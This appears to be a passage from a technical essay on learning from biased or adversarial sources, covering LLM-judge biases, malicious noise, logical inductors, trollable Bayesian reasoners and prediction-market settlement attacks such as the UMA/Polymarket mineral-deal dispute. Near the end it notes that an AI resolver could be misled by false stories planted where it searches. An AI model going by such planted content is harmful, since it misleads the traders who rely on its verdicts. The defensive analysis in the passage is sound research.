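In their main example, the world is in state A or state B, and two people see the same endless series of signals, each of which is a or b. If both know that a signal matches the state 75% of the time, they will see about 75% a's in state A and 25% in state B. Both will therefore learn the state and agree, whatever their priors.

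Now suppose each person is slightly unsure how often the signals match the state. The first is 99% sure that the rate is within half a percentage point of 75%, and leaves a 1% chance that it could be anything from 0 to 100%. The second has the same kind of belief, but centred on 77%. At the start, the first gives state A a probability of 1/3 and the second gives it 2/3.

Suppose 75% of the signals are a's. For the first person, this frequency is about 9,900 times as likely in state A as in state B, so the probability of A rises to 99.98%. For the second person, 75% lies outside the expected range. It can occur only if the rate could have been anything, in which case it is equally likely in both states, so the second person concludes that the signals are uninformative and keeps the probability of A at 2/3. If the frequency is 77%, the second person learns the state and the first doesn't. At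 any other frequency, at least one of them keeps their prior, and their probabilities for A always end up about a third or more apart.

Both can foresee this, as each is at least 99% sure of learning the state and equally sure that the other will not. This remains true as the doubt shrinks from 1% towards zero, provided that the expected ranges also narrow and never overlap, even if their centres move closer together. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that any model in which people know how to read the signals can be made to produce lasting disagreement by adding an arbitrarily small amount of doubt. Learning itself is robust, in that each person's confidence in eventually learning the state approaches certainty as the doubt vanishes.

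Acemoglu and colleagues argue that some doubt about the reliability of signals is reasonable. For example, radioactive residue at three sites is strong evidence that a country has a secret weapons programme, but if inspectors found residue everywhere they looked, they would begin to suspect their instruments. Someone with no doubt about the signals can't become suspicious in this way. Suppose a person is sure that 75% of signals will be a's in state A and 25% in state B. After an endless series with 60% a's, they become certain of state A, although under their assumptions neither state could produce 60%.

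Under the theorem, some small doubts cause lasting disagreement and many others don't, depending on how quickly a person's probabilities fall off away from the expected rate. If they fall off exponentially, as in a normal distribution, the disagreement vanishes along with the doubt, but if they fall off only as a power of the distance (fat tails), the disagreement persists. Suppose two people with even priors expect rates of 80% and 60%, and their probabilities fall off with the square of the distance. If 80% of the signals are a's, the first person becomes almost certain of state A, while the second eventually assigns it only 80%. The gap closes as their expected rates come together, so in this family of cases a large disagreement requires a real difference of opinion about the signals. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that people with only slight doubts can agree closely for a long time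 before they drift apart.

The two people agree about the signals throughout. Both come to expect 75% a's in the future, and neither could win money from the other by betting on the next signal. They disagree about the state, and no signal will settle that disagreement. Likewise, the two logical inductors agreed on every report but priced the claim about the drug trial at 70 and 30 cents.

### What contradictions can expose

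Because claims are logically connected, a biased source may contradict itself. A labeller who agrees with everything will accept both a claim and its negation, and one of those verdicts must be wrong. If exactly one of ten rival claims is true and the source marks three of them as true, at least two of its ten verdicts are wrong. Constraints like these show that some verdicts are wrong, but not which ones.

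Sometimes a constraint identifies a bias exactly. Language models that judge which of two answers is better often favour the one in a particular position. *BayesJudge* (2026) shows that verdicts in a single order can't separate this bias from a real preference. Verdicts in both orders can, because swapping the answers doesn't change which is better. A judge that always picks the first answer will contradict itself when the order is reversed.

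A bias can also satisfy every constraint. A kitchen scale that adds 2 grams to every reading shows 102 grams for 100 grams of flour, 52 for 50 grams of sugar and 152 for both together. The separate readings sum to 154, which is 2 grams more than the combined reading, and that difference is exactly the error. But a scale that reads 2% too high shows 102, 51 and 153 grams. These readings add up, and so will any others from that scale, because they would all be correct if everything weighed 2% more.

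Some language models' preference for elaborate answers is a bias of this second kind. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies a standard model in which the chance that a judge prefers one answer depends on the difference in quality plus a bonus for elaboration. If an elaborate answer and a plain one are equally good and the bonus is 1 unit, the judge picks the elaborate answer 73% of the time. It would do the same if that answer were 1 unit better and there were no bonus. In general, shifting any amount from the bonus to the quality of every elaborate answer leaves the model's predicted verdicts unchanged.

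The researchers confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. Every size of bonus fitted the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this. Software designed to remove the bias therefore relies on an assumption, usually that quality and elaboration are unrelated. The researchers designed their own test so that this was true, and the correction helped five biased but otherwise competent judges find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers. Where better answers really are more elaborate, the same correction can make the ranking worse. The strongest models did not show this bias.

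Xu and colleagues solve the problem by adding a constraint. They have the judge compare a terse and an elaborate version of the same answer, with the same content in each. If both versions have the same quality by construction, a preference for the elaborate one can come only from the bonus, and the data then determine the bonus's size. A 100-gram weight would reveal the kitchen scale's error in the same way, and both methods rely on someone who already knows part of the truth.

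Some false sentences of arithmetic would pass every such check. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. Adding the false sentence "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic" therefore never produces a contradiction. A deductive process that output this sentence along with all the theorems would also output, for each number, the statement that it doesn't encode such a proof. Anyone who checked these statements one at a time would find each of them correct, while the price of the false sentence went to $1.

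## Adversarial settlement by false verdicts or selected truths

An adversary can choose each verdict to mislead a particular learner and adapt to what that learner already believes, whereas a thermometer that reads two degrees high has the same error for everyone who uses it. The adversary can mislead with false verdicts, or with true ones by choosing which truths to assert and in what order.

### A small share of malicious errors

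Angluin and Laird's learner can reach any accuracy as long as the errors are random and the noise rate is below 1/2. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a harsher model called malicious noise, which Valiant had introduced in 1985. Each example the learner requests is genuine with probability 1 − β. Otherwise, an adversary supplies any example it likes, with any label. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule and everything the learner has computed so far.

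Suppose the learner must err on less than a fraction ε of genuine examples. Kearns and Li prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if β, the fraction of training examples the adversary controls, is ε/(1 + ε) or more. For ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. More data doesn't help, because the adversary can make two different rules produce the same data.

For example, suppose a learner has to find out which samples contain a banned substance, and can ask for samples with it or without it. Two rules are possible. Under both, black samples contain the substance and clear ones don't. Under the first rule, red samples also contain it and blue ones don't. The second rule reverses red and blue. Whichever rule is correct, 10% of the samples with the substance are coloured, and so are 10% of those without it. The adversary replaces one sample in 11 with one of the wrong colour. On average,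 11 samples that the learner receives as containing the substance then look like this.

| Correct rule | Black | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 genuine | 1 genuine | 1 false |
| Second | 9 genuine | 1 false | 1 genuine |

Whichever rule is correct, the learner sees nine black samples, one red and one blue among those it receives as containing the substance. Among those it receives as free of the substance, nine are clear, one is red and one is blue. To err on less than 10% of each kind, the learner has to classify both red and blue samples correctly. But an algorithm that reliably does so when the first rule is correct will give the same answers when the second is correct, and they will be wrong. An adversary who controls more than one sample in 11 can produce the same mixture by sometimes supplying a genuine sample.

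Just below the limit, learning is possible but requires many examples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that if β is smaller than ε/(1 + ε) by a margin Δ, a learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is the VC dimension. For ε = 0.1, reducing the margin from 1 percentage point to 0.1 raises the first term from 1,000 to 100,000. If the list of rules is finite and β is below ε/4, the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples is good enough, although finding it may take a long time.

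Learners who see only positive examples can tolerate even less noise. Suppose the correct rule is a list of features that must be present or must be absent, drawn from 101 possible features. Kearns and Li show that a learner who sees only items that satisfy the rule can't guarantee an error below 10% with malicious noise of 0.1%.

The adversary is stronger in the "nasty noise" model, where it sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that in several adversarial models, including this one, the noise rate is essentially a lower limit on the error rate any learner can achieve.

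Malicious noise does so much damage because the adversary can concentrate it. In the example, only 9% of the samples are false. But if the learner requests both kinds of sample equally often, the red samples it receives are labelled as containing the substance as often as they are labelled free of it. The noise rate is effectively 50% for the two colours that distinguish the rules.

The Massart noise model excludes this kind of attack. The adversary can change only the labels, not the samples, and may choose a different error rate for each kind of sample, up to a cap below 1/2. With a cap of 40%, at least 60% of the labels on red samples are correct on average, so enough of them will reveal the true label. A rule that errs on a fraction ε of samples disagrees with at least 0.2ε more of the labels than the correct rule does. Picking the rule with the fewest disagreements therefore still works,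 as it does with random errors. This argument assumes that all samples with the same features have the same true label, so it doesn't apply to the blurry X-rays, where patients whose images look alike may be ill or healthy.

These results concern the overall error rate, but attackers often care about one case, and a learner that is right about 99% of claims may still be wrong about the one an attacker chose. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) distinguishes the classic adversary, who wants to raise the error rate, from one who wants errors on particular items. The second kind is a realistic threat to spam filters and fake-review detectors.

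### When the number of false verdicts is limited

An adversary who can falsify only a fixed number of verdicts does limited damage. Researchers usually study this as prediction with expert advice. In each round, a learner divides its trust among N forecasters, who then incur losses between 0 and 1. The learner's loss is the average of theirs, weighted by its trust. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best forecaster.

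*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the true losses come from a fixed distribution and that the best forecaster's average loss is at least Δ lower than anyone else's. An adversary alters the losses before the learner sees them. The corruption level C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any forecaster's loss in that round. A false verdict on one claim changes a loss by at most 1, so C is at most the number of false verdicts.

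In round t, the learner trusts each forecaster in proportion to exp(−ηₜL), where L is the forecaster's total observed loss so far and ηₜ = √(ln N/t). It doesn't need to know C or Δ. Its expected regret is at most on the order of

(ln N)/Δ + C

however many rounds there are. The proof is simplest if the learner knows Δ and uses a fixed step size η. Amir and colleagues show that the expected regret R then satisfies

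R ≤ (ln N)/η + 2C + (η/Δ)R

The first term is the regret from finding the best forecaster, and the second covers the altered losses. The third is the regret from reacting to individual losses, and it is large only if the total regret R is large. When η = Δ/2, the third term equals R/2, so R is at most 4(ln N)/Δ + 4C.

For 1,000 forecasters and a gap of 0.1, (ln N)/Δ is about 69. Up to constant factors, 100 false verdicts raise the regret to about 169, even over a million rounds. If an adversary controls every loss, the best possible guarantee for a million rounds is about 2,600, and it covers only the losses the learner observes.

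No learner can avoid the term C. Suppose one of two forecasters is always right and the other always wrong, and the adversary reports a loss of 0 for both in the first C rounds. The learner can only guess which is better, so its expected loss in those rounds is C/2.

The effect of false verdicts also depends on how the learner updates its weights. It can multiply the previous weights by a new factor each round or recompute them from the total losses. The two methods are equivalent when the step size is fixed. When the step size shrinks over time, the multiplicative method gives more influence to early losses, including corrupted ones, and its regret can grow in proportion to C/Δ. With a gap of Δ = 0.1, each false verdict might then add about ten times as much regret.

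*On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) proves a better bound, on the order of (ln N)/Δ + √(C(ln N)/Δ), for regret measured by the corrupted losses. In the example with 1,000 forecasters and 10,000 false verdicts, this bound would be about 900 instead of about 10,000. Ito points out that the right measure depends on the application. The smaller figure applies to traders, because they are paid according to the verdicts, but people who want to know whether the claims are true need the regret on the true losses, for which the bound of Amir and colleagues is the best possible.

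If an adversary falsifies a fixed share of all verdicts, C grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The bound on average regret per round then levels off at a value proportional to that share instead of falling to zero, much like the limit Kearns and Li found for malicious noise. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) extends the corruption budget to losses with no fixed upper limit.

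An adversary with a limited budget does more damage if the learner sees only the results of its own choices. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) studies learners whose actions are lists of d numbers, facing an adversary who can alter each result after seeing the action. If the adversary's total budget is C, the extra loss from corruption is proportional to d × C, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The usual algorithms for such problems give more weight to results from actions they rarely try, so an adversary gains most by altering those results. Random audits have the same weakness. If an auditor checks 1% of claims and counts each result 100 times to represent the rest, one falsified result also counts 100 times.

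### Settling against the price

A logical inductor can also tolerate a finite number of false verdicts. Suppose the deductive process asserts the negation of 100 claims in an efficient sequence of true ones. A trader that never has more than one unsettled share loses at most $100 because of those verdicts. If the market underpriced the sequence infinitely often, the trader's gains would still grow without limit. The price of the nth claim on day n therefore still approaches $1, provided the false verdicts don't contradict anything else the process asserts. The prices of the 100 negated claims end up at $0 and stay there.

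Even if an adversary falsifies verdicts forever, the prices of reports may stay accurate. If the adversary reverses the verdict on every claim whose number ends in 7, traders will learn this rule, as they did with the drug test's reaction to cough medicine. To make traders misprice reports, the adversary needs a rule they can't anticipate, and can get one by using the market's prices.

Suppose the source waits until the market has posted its price on day n for the report "the source will mark claim n true". The source later marks the claim true if that price is below 50 cents and false otherwise, so each verdict goes against the market's prediction. The deductive process remains computable, because a program can compute the price before the verdict is due.

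These reports behave like the sentence χ, which is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem on paradox resistance covers any efficiently computable sequence of such sentences, with any threshold p between 0 and 1 in place of 50 cents. They prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p as n grows.

To see why, suppose the price of a report fell below 48 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy a share each time and always receive $1, because the source marks the claim as true whenever the price is that low. To satisfy the continuity rule, the trader would buy a full share below 48 cents, a fraction of a share between 48 and 49, and nothing above 49. It would gain without limit and never lose a settled bet. If the price rose above 52 cents infinitely often, another trader could likewise profit by selling. The same argument works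 for any margin around 50 cents, so the price must approach 50.

The verdict on each claim then depends on whether the price is a tiny amount above or below 50 cents. Continuous trading strategies can't make unlimited profits from such small differences. The market prices the verdicts as well as any efficient trader could, but they contain no information about the claims because the source never checks the claims.

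An adversary who controls only some of the verdicts can move the price less. Suppose all the claims are true and an adversary controls one verdict in ten, at times that no efficient trader can predict. If the adversary marks a claim as false only when the price is above 95 cents, the price will settle near 95 cents, because sellers profit above that level, where only 90% of shares pay out, and buyers profit below it, where all of them do. With other thresholds, the adversary could hold the price anywhere between 90 cents and $1.

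### Misleading with true theorems

All these attacks require false verdicts, or at least verdicts given without regard to the truth. But a source that asserts only theorems can still mislead some reasoners. Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* considers a Bayesian whose probabilities are computable, respect the logical connectives and are above 0 for every theorem. The Bayesian conditions on each theorem it hears. Demski shows that someone who chooses which theorems to announce can push its belief in a sentence up and down as often as they like.

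The simplest version of the proof, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, relies on the fact that no program that always gives an answer can output "yes" for every theorem of arithmetic and "no" for every sentence that arithmetic refutes. Take any sentence φ that the Bayesian considers uncertain. If every theorem had a probability above 50% conditional on φ, every refutable sentence would have one below 50%, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then tell the two apart by computing these probabilities, which is impossible. So some theorem ψ has a probability of 50% or less conditional on φ.

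The adversary searches for such a ψ and announces "φ implies ψ". This is a theorem because ψ is. It excludes the case where φ is true and ψ is false, and leaves the odds of φ at

P(φ and ψ) : P(not φ)

Suppose φ starts at 50% and ψ has a probability of 40% if φ is true. Then "φ and ψ" has a probability of 20%, "φ and not ψ" 30%, and "not φ" 50%. The announcement rules out "φ and not ψ", so the probability of φ falls to 20/70, or about 29%.

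In general, each such announcement at least halves the odds. The updated probabilities are still computable and coherent, so the adversary can find another theorem and repeat the process. Ten announcements reduce a probability of 50% to less than 0.1%. The adversary can raise it again by announcing theorems of the form "not φ implies ψ", each of which at least doubles the odds.

If arithmetic never settles φ, the swings can continue forever. If it does settle φ, the adversary can first make the Bayesian almost certain of the wrong answer. Similarly, a mathematician may doubt the axiom of choice after learning that it implies that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size (the Banach–Tarski paradox).

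Demski also considered a Bayesian that conditions on "φ implies ψ is provable" instead of the theorem itself, and found that the adversary could manipulate many of its beliefs too. He worried less about hostile announcers than about reasoners misleading themselves. A mathematician has to choose which theorems to try to prove next, and a poor choice could produce the same swings in belief without any adversary.

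### A prior that limits the manipulation

One diagnosis is that the Bayesian conditions on what it hears without considering why it heard it. Someone who sees only red balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether a friend picked the balls at random or was looking for red ones. Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that includes a simple model of how the announcements arise.

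1. Give every sentence φ a positive weight μ(φ), so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Draw sentences one at a time with these weights. Whenever a sentence contradicts the earlier ones under the logical connectives, discard it and draw again.
3. Treat the resulting endless sequence as the list of everything nature will announce, in order. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears somewhere in this list.
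4. When the nth announcement turns out to be ψ, condition on "the nth sentence in the list is ψ", and not merely on ψ being true.

Conditioning on the position doesn't change the weights for the next draw, except that sentences contradicting the list can no longer appear. As long as the list implies neither φ nor "not φ", either one could come next, so the probability of φ stays between μ(φ) and 1 − μ(not φ). If both sentences have a weight of 1%, no sequence of announcements can push the probability of φ below 1% or above 99% without settling φ.

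The adversary can still make φ less probable by announcing "φ implies ψ", because drawing "not ψ" would then rule out φ. But the chance of drawing "not ψ" next depends on the weight of "not ψ", and all the weights add up to 1. So φ keeps at least a 1% chance of being drawn next, no matter how many such implications the adversary announces.

These limits are weak for most sentences, because at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 1% or more. If φ and "not φ" each have a weight of one in a billion, the limits allow almost any probability for φ.

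The probabilities also converge. Suppose φ has a weight of 1% and the source never settles it. Some finite set of sentences includes φ and has 99.99% of the total weight. If we draw sentences until either φ or one outside the set appears, φ comes first about 99% of the time, so sentences outside the set have little influence on whether φ ends up in the list.

The sentences in the set have only finitely many combinations of truth values, so after some day the announcements exclude no more of them. From then on, the probability of φ can move by only about a percentage point, and a larger set makes this margin as small as we like. Demski notes that the limit depends only on which sentences the source eventually announces, not their order. If the source eventually announces every theorem of arithmetic, the limit gives each theorem a probability of 1.

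A logical inductor also converges under the adversary's announcements, because a trader that bought low and sold high would collect its profits in cash whatever the source asserted. The announcements are all true, so they form a consistent deductive process. Demski's proof doesn't apply to the inductor, because the proof assumes probabilities that are coherent every day and change by conditioning, while the inductor's prices need to be coherent only in the limit.

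Eisenstat's prior reaches the same limit for every order of announcements, which the inductor's convergence theorem doesn't guarantee. An adversary who eventually announces every theorem may keep the inductor's probabilities for some of them too low for a long time. But because of provability induction, the adversary can't do this to infinitely many theorems in a sequence that a program can efficiently list.

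### Learning how the source selects

Eisenstat's prior prevents unlimited manipulation by assuming that the source draws its announcements with fixed weights. Its probability for the next sentence still rests on that assumption after a thousand implications that all count against φ, when a person would suspect that somebody was choosing the theorems.

The standard Bayesian way to handle a suspicion that evidence was selected is to condition on how it was selected too. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* imagines a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie but may leave things out. Suppose the box has ten signs, each of which is favourable with probability 60% if there is a diamond and 40% if there isn't, and the arguer mentions five favourable ones. A buyer who starts at 50% and conditions only on these five signs arrives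 at odds of 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. A buyer who knows that the arguer would have mentioned every favourable sign can infer that the other five are unfavourable. These cancel out the five favourable signs, so the probability stays at 50%.

This calculation requires knowing how the arguer selects statements, or at least assigning probabilities to the possible ways. Demski later argued that a Bayesian can't do this if the speaker might be any computer program. Suppose a listener has computable beliefs, is certain that the speaker is honest, and gives some probability to every program that might be producing the statements. One such program lists all the theorems of arithmetic. If the speaker's statements keep matching this list, the listener will eventually be more than 50% sure that this program is producing them.

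From then on, the listener must give each theorem a probability above 50% of being on the speaker's list. Because the speaker is honest, the listener must also give each theorem a probability above 50% of being true, and each refutable sentence a probability below 50%. The listener's computable beliefs would then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. So no listener can meet all these conditions.

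Some readers asked why the listener couldn't be sure of the program and still be mistaken about what it will print. Demski replied that a Bayesian can't be sure of one and wrong about the other, because a hypothesis that determines every future statement has those consequences from the start. Another objection was that the difficulty comes from predicting everything a program will ever output, and has little to do with honesty or filtering. Demski answered that each assumption is acceptable on its own. The listener can have a perfect model of the speaker among its hypotheses if it doesn't also have to believe whatever the speaker says. But he agreed that the argument was better understood as a limit on how much learning one could add to Eisenstat's prior.

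The objection about filtering seems right, since the speaker in the proof eventually states every theorem and hides nothing. The result still matters for filtered evidence, because a listener who wants to detect any computable method of selection must consider this wide range of hypotheses.

A logical inductor avoids the contradiction because it doesn't have to draw every consequence at once. Suppose the deductive process asserts "if the speaker says T, then T" for every sentence T. For an efficient sequence of theorems, the inductor can learn both that the speaker will state the nth theorem and that the theorem is true, with its day-n prices for both claims approaching $1 as n grows. On day n, theorems much later in the sequence can still be priced far too low, so no single day's prices have to separate all the theorems from all the refutable sentences.

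A source that asserts only truths can still be unsafe to learn from, because it may leave some bets unsettled. Its soundness keeps the true world plausible, so a trader that bets on the truth never loses a settled bet. But suppose a registry eventually confirms every successful drug trial and never reports the failures, and that shares in "trial n succeeded" sell for 90 cents although only 40% of trials succeed. A trader that sells these shares loses 10 cents on every confirmed success. The failures are never settled, so a world in which those trials also succeeded remains plausible. In that world, the trader's losses grow without limit as it sells more shares, so it can't exploit the market.

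## Settlement that traders can influence

A trader who holds the right shares gets paid for a false verdict, whereas an adversary who has made no bets gains only the learner's mistake. In real prediction markets, people who bet on a claim can sometimes vote on the verdict, bribe the voters, or change the event itself (outcome manipulation).

A logical inductor's traders can't influence settlement, because nothing they buy or sell changes what Peano arithmetic proves. The definition of exploitation depends on this, since it considers whether some trader could have made unlimited profits with the prices and the deductive process held fixed. If a trader can also vote on verdicts, its profits depend on its votes, which the definition doesn't cover.

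### The price forecasts the verdict

Shares pay according to the verdict, so traders have to allow for the chance that somebody will corrupt it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that two governments will sign a deal, and a 10% chance that someone will force a "yes" verdict if they don't. A "yes" share is then worth

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.118

or about 12 cents, six times the probability of a deal. This is the formula for class-conditional noise again, with an error rate of 0 for true claims and 10% for false ones. But here the error rate depends on the market itself. Forcing a false verdict pays best when losing shares are cheap and plentiful, so an error rate measured on small markets may not apply to a large one.

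Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, describe how the attack works. Once the true outcome is clear, shares in the losing side trade near zero. An attacker buys them and then corrupts the settlement, so that they pay out in full. If the attacker buys N shares at price c, spends K on corrupting the verdict and succeeds with probability s, the expected profit is

N(s − c) − K

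A million shares at 5 cents cost $50,000. If corrupting the verdict costs another $200,000 and is certain to work, the attacker makes $750,000. The attack is profitable on average if its chance of success is above 25%. In practice, such a large purchase would raise the price, and the attacker can't win more than the other side has at stake.

Other traders may see the attack coming and buy too. In this example, forcing the verdict is profitable as long as the shares cost less than 80 cents. Suppose an attacker forces the verdict on each false claim in an infinite series whenever the price is below 80 cents, and otherwise lets the true verdict stand. The reports then behave like sentences that are true exactly when their own price is below 80 cents. The theorem on paradox resistance implies that a logical inductor's price for them would approach 80 cents, even though every claim is false.

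### The dispute over the mineral deal

Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based prediction market, relies on holders of a digital token called UMA to settle disputes. Someone first proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone can then challenge the proposal within two hours by posting a bond too (Fortune, 2024). If nobody does, the proposal stands. Otherwise, people who have staked UMA tokens (locked them up as a deposit) vote on the outcome. About 1.5% of proposals are disputed, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026).

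In March 2025, Polymarket users bet on whether Ukraine would accept a mineral deal with the United States by the end of the month. Liu and colleagues put total trading in the market at about $7 million. Public evidence showed that the two countries had not yet reached a qualifying agreement. Somebody proposed "yes" as the outcome anyway, another participant challenged it, and the token holders voted for "yes". The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025) reports that the price of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25.

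Suspicion fell on one large voter. According to *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, this voter voted "yes" and had about 1.3 million tokens, enough to be one of the five largest stakers. Malwa (2025) reports that Polymarket admitted the market had settled too soon but denied that this was a "market failure" that would justify refunds.

A "yes" share bought for 9 cents paid a dollar, so the verdict could have been very profitable. But according to the report on the large voter, nobody seems to have made much money from it. The $7 million counts every trade, including shares that changed hands several times, so it doesn't measure the possible gain. The evidence that the verdict was false is therefore much stronger than the evidence that anyone forced it for profit. A large voter who misread the rules could have produced the same verdict.

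UMA penalises incorrect votes, but it counts a vote as incorrect when it differs from the winning verdict. When a false verdict wins, UMA therefore penalises those who voted for the true one.

### Feeds, operators, votes and appeals

Liu and colleagues compare methods of settling markets by how many kinds of question each method can handle, how much work it requires from the platform's operator, and how well it resists errors and manipulation.

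| Who or what decides | Example | Questions it can settle | Operator's work | If someone tries to corrupt the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic data feed | Chainlink | Those with a suitable feed, such as prices | Little | Fixed rules combine the data |
| Operator | Kalshi | Almost any | Every market | The operator can prevent it |
| Token-holder vote | UMA, Augur | Almost any | Little | Nothing corrects a corrupt majority |
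| Vote with review on appeal | Design by Liu and colleagues | Almost any | Little | Reviewers confiscate the stakes behind a false verdict |

Even when a data feed is correct, traders can change the event it reports. Someone who has bet on the price of a cryptocurrency can buy or sell the currency just before settlement to move the price. Liu and colleagues mention a study of this kind of manipulation in markets that settle on Chainlink's feeds, but their own work is about manipulation of the verdict.

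Their design keeps UMA's proposals, challenges and votes, because most disputes are routine. Of 3,323 past UMA votes, 54% ended in the verdict "too early", meaning someone had proposed an outcome before the rules allowed it. After a vote, anyone can post a bond and appeal to a more trusted reviewer. If the appeal succeeds, the reviewer takes the stakes of those who voted for the false outcome and uses them to compensate the traders who lost money, but the original payout stands.

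This deters an attack if the attackers would lose at least as much as they could gain. Let π be the largest possible gain from a false verdict, α the share of the votes needed to control the outcome, and W the total stake behind the vote. The condition for a single market is

W ≥ π/α

UMA's threshold is 65%, so if a false verdict could earn $1.3 million, the vote needs $2 million behind it to make an attacker risk that much. With only $1 million behind the vote, an attacker could risk $650,000 to win $1.3 million.

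Checking each market separately is not enough, because the same stake can back several markets. Suppose a single voter's $1 million backs two markets, and a false verdict in either would earn the voter $600,000. Each market needs about $923,000 in stake, so each passes the test on its own. Corrupting one would earn $600,000 and cost $650,000, but corrupting both would earn $1.2 million and cost at most the voter's $1 million. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each market's requirement among its voters in proportion to their votes, and require that no voter's total across all markets exceed their stake. They prove that no group of voters can profit from an attack if both conditions hold.

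Voters also need a reason to check the evidence. To estimate the cost of giving them one, Liu and colleagues simulated their design on 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets, using the actual stakes of UMA voters at the time. They measured the possible gain from corrupting a vote by the market's open interest, the total value of its unsettled bets. In 24 markets, open interest exceeded the value of the stake needed to control the vote. The deterrent in those markets was even weaker because UMA has no procedure for confiscating the stakes of a corrupt majority. A scandal might reduce the value of the attackers' tokens, but the size of that loss isn't tied to what they gained.

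For the other markets, the researchers ran 1,000 simulations of the cost of checking the evidence in each of three scenarios. If checking costs a voter $0.20 on average, a total reward of about $20 is enough for 99% of markets. The reward needed rises to $120 if checking costs $1, and to $480 if it costs $4, which is still less than the usual bond. The rewards are low partly because one or a few large voters can often supply all the stake a market needs.

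These figures show that the design would be affordable, but they don't test whether people would behave as the model assumes. The proof of security also assumes that someone appeals every corrupted verdict in time and that the reviewer always punishes the right voters. The design therefore still needs a trusted source, though much less often. The design also assumes that every question has a clear answer. Other Polymarket disputes concerned whether President Zelenskyy's outfit counted as a suit, and whether a company's sale of Bitcoin counted if it happened before the deadline but became public afterwards. A reviewer can't fairly punish voters for a wrong answer when the rules allow either answer.

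### AI systems as resolvers

An AI system that holds no shares has no financial reason to give a false verdict, but it can make mistakes. Kota tested three inexpensive language models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. All three received the same search results for each question. Their verdicts differed from Kalshi's at the following rates.

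| Method | Questions covered | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | All | 17.6% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | All | 16.6% |
| Debate among the models | All | about 24% |
| Only unanimous, confident verdicts | 47% | 2.1% |

Voting helped little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. If errors were independent, three models that were each right 82% of the time would give a correct majority 91% of the time. Debate did harm because confident but wrong models persuaded others to abandon correct answers.

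Kota suggests settling the unanimous, confident cases automatically and sending the rest to people. The rest are much harder, and the overall figures imply that the weighted vote got about 29% of them wrong. Accuracy varied by subject, from above 92% for sports and finance to below 67% for cryptocurrency and companies. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. But even a very capable model relies on what it reads, so a trader who can't buy its vote might still mislead it by planting a false story where it will search.

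### Paying arbiters to agree

Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, study how to settle a market without a trusted verdict. A group of arbiters, some of whom may hold shares, reports what happened. Each share pays a dollar times the fraction of arbiters who report "yes", so it pays 70 cents if seven out of ten do. Traders therefore bet explicitly on the reports instead of the event.

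This payout rule limits how much an arbiter can gain by lying. In a majority vote, a single arbiter can sometimes change the value of every share by a dollar. With ten arbiters and fractional payouts, one report changes it by only 10 cents, so an arbiter with 500 shares can gain at most $50.

The market then pays arbiters enough for honest reports to outweigh that gain. It compares each arbiter's report with another randomly chosen arbiter's report. The arbiter earns k(1 − c) if both report "yes", kc if both report "no", and nothing if they disagree. Here k sets the size of the payments and c is a number between 0 and 1.

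Let μ₁ be the probability that another arbiter has seen evidence for "yes" given that this one has, and μ₀ the same probability given that this one has seen evidence for "no". If the others are honest, an arbiter who has seen evidence for "yes" expects k(1 − c)μ₁ from reporting it and kc(1 − μ₁) from lying, so honesty earns k(μ₁ − c) more on average. For an arbiter who has seen evidence for "no", honesty earns k(c − μ₀) more. Honesty therefore has the higher expected payoff in both cases if μ₀ < c < μ₁.

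An earlier version of this scheme used the market's closing price for c, which can make one of the advantages very small. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, a few arbiters read only partisan news, the closing price is 0.89, μ₁ is at most 0.9 and μ₀ may be around 0.1. Honesty is worth 0.79k to an arbiter who has seen evidence for "no" but only 0.01k to one who has seen evidence for "yes". Freeman and colleagues therefore set c halfway between μ₀ and μ₁, here at 0.5, which makes honesty worth 0.4k to either arbiter.

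To outweigh the $50 gained from lying, k must be at least $125. An honest arbiter then expects to earn about $56, so ten arbiters cost about $560. A 2% trading fee would cover this if traders put about $28,000 at risk. Vague questions cost more because one arbiter's impression is weaker evidence of what the others saw. If μ₁ − μ₀ were 0.2 instead of 0.8, for example, k would have to be at least $500.

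The fee also makes it harder to buy losing shares cheaply. With a 2% fee, selling a share that is certain to lose isn't worthwhile below about 2 cents, so traders have no reason to push the price lower. At that price, $100 buys at most about 5,000 of these shares.

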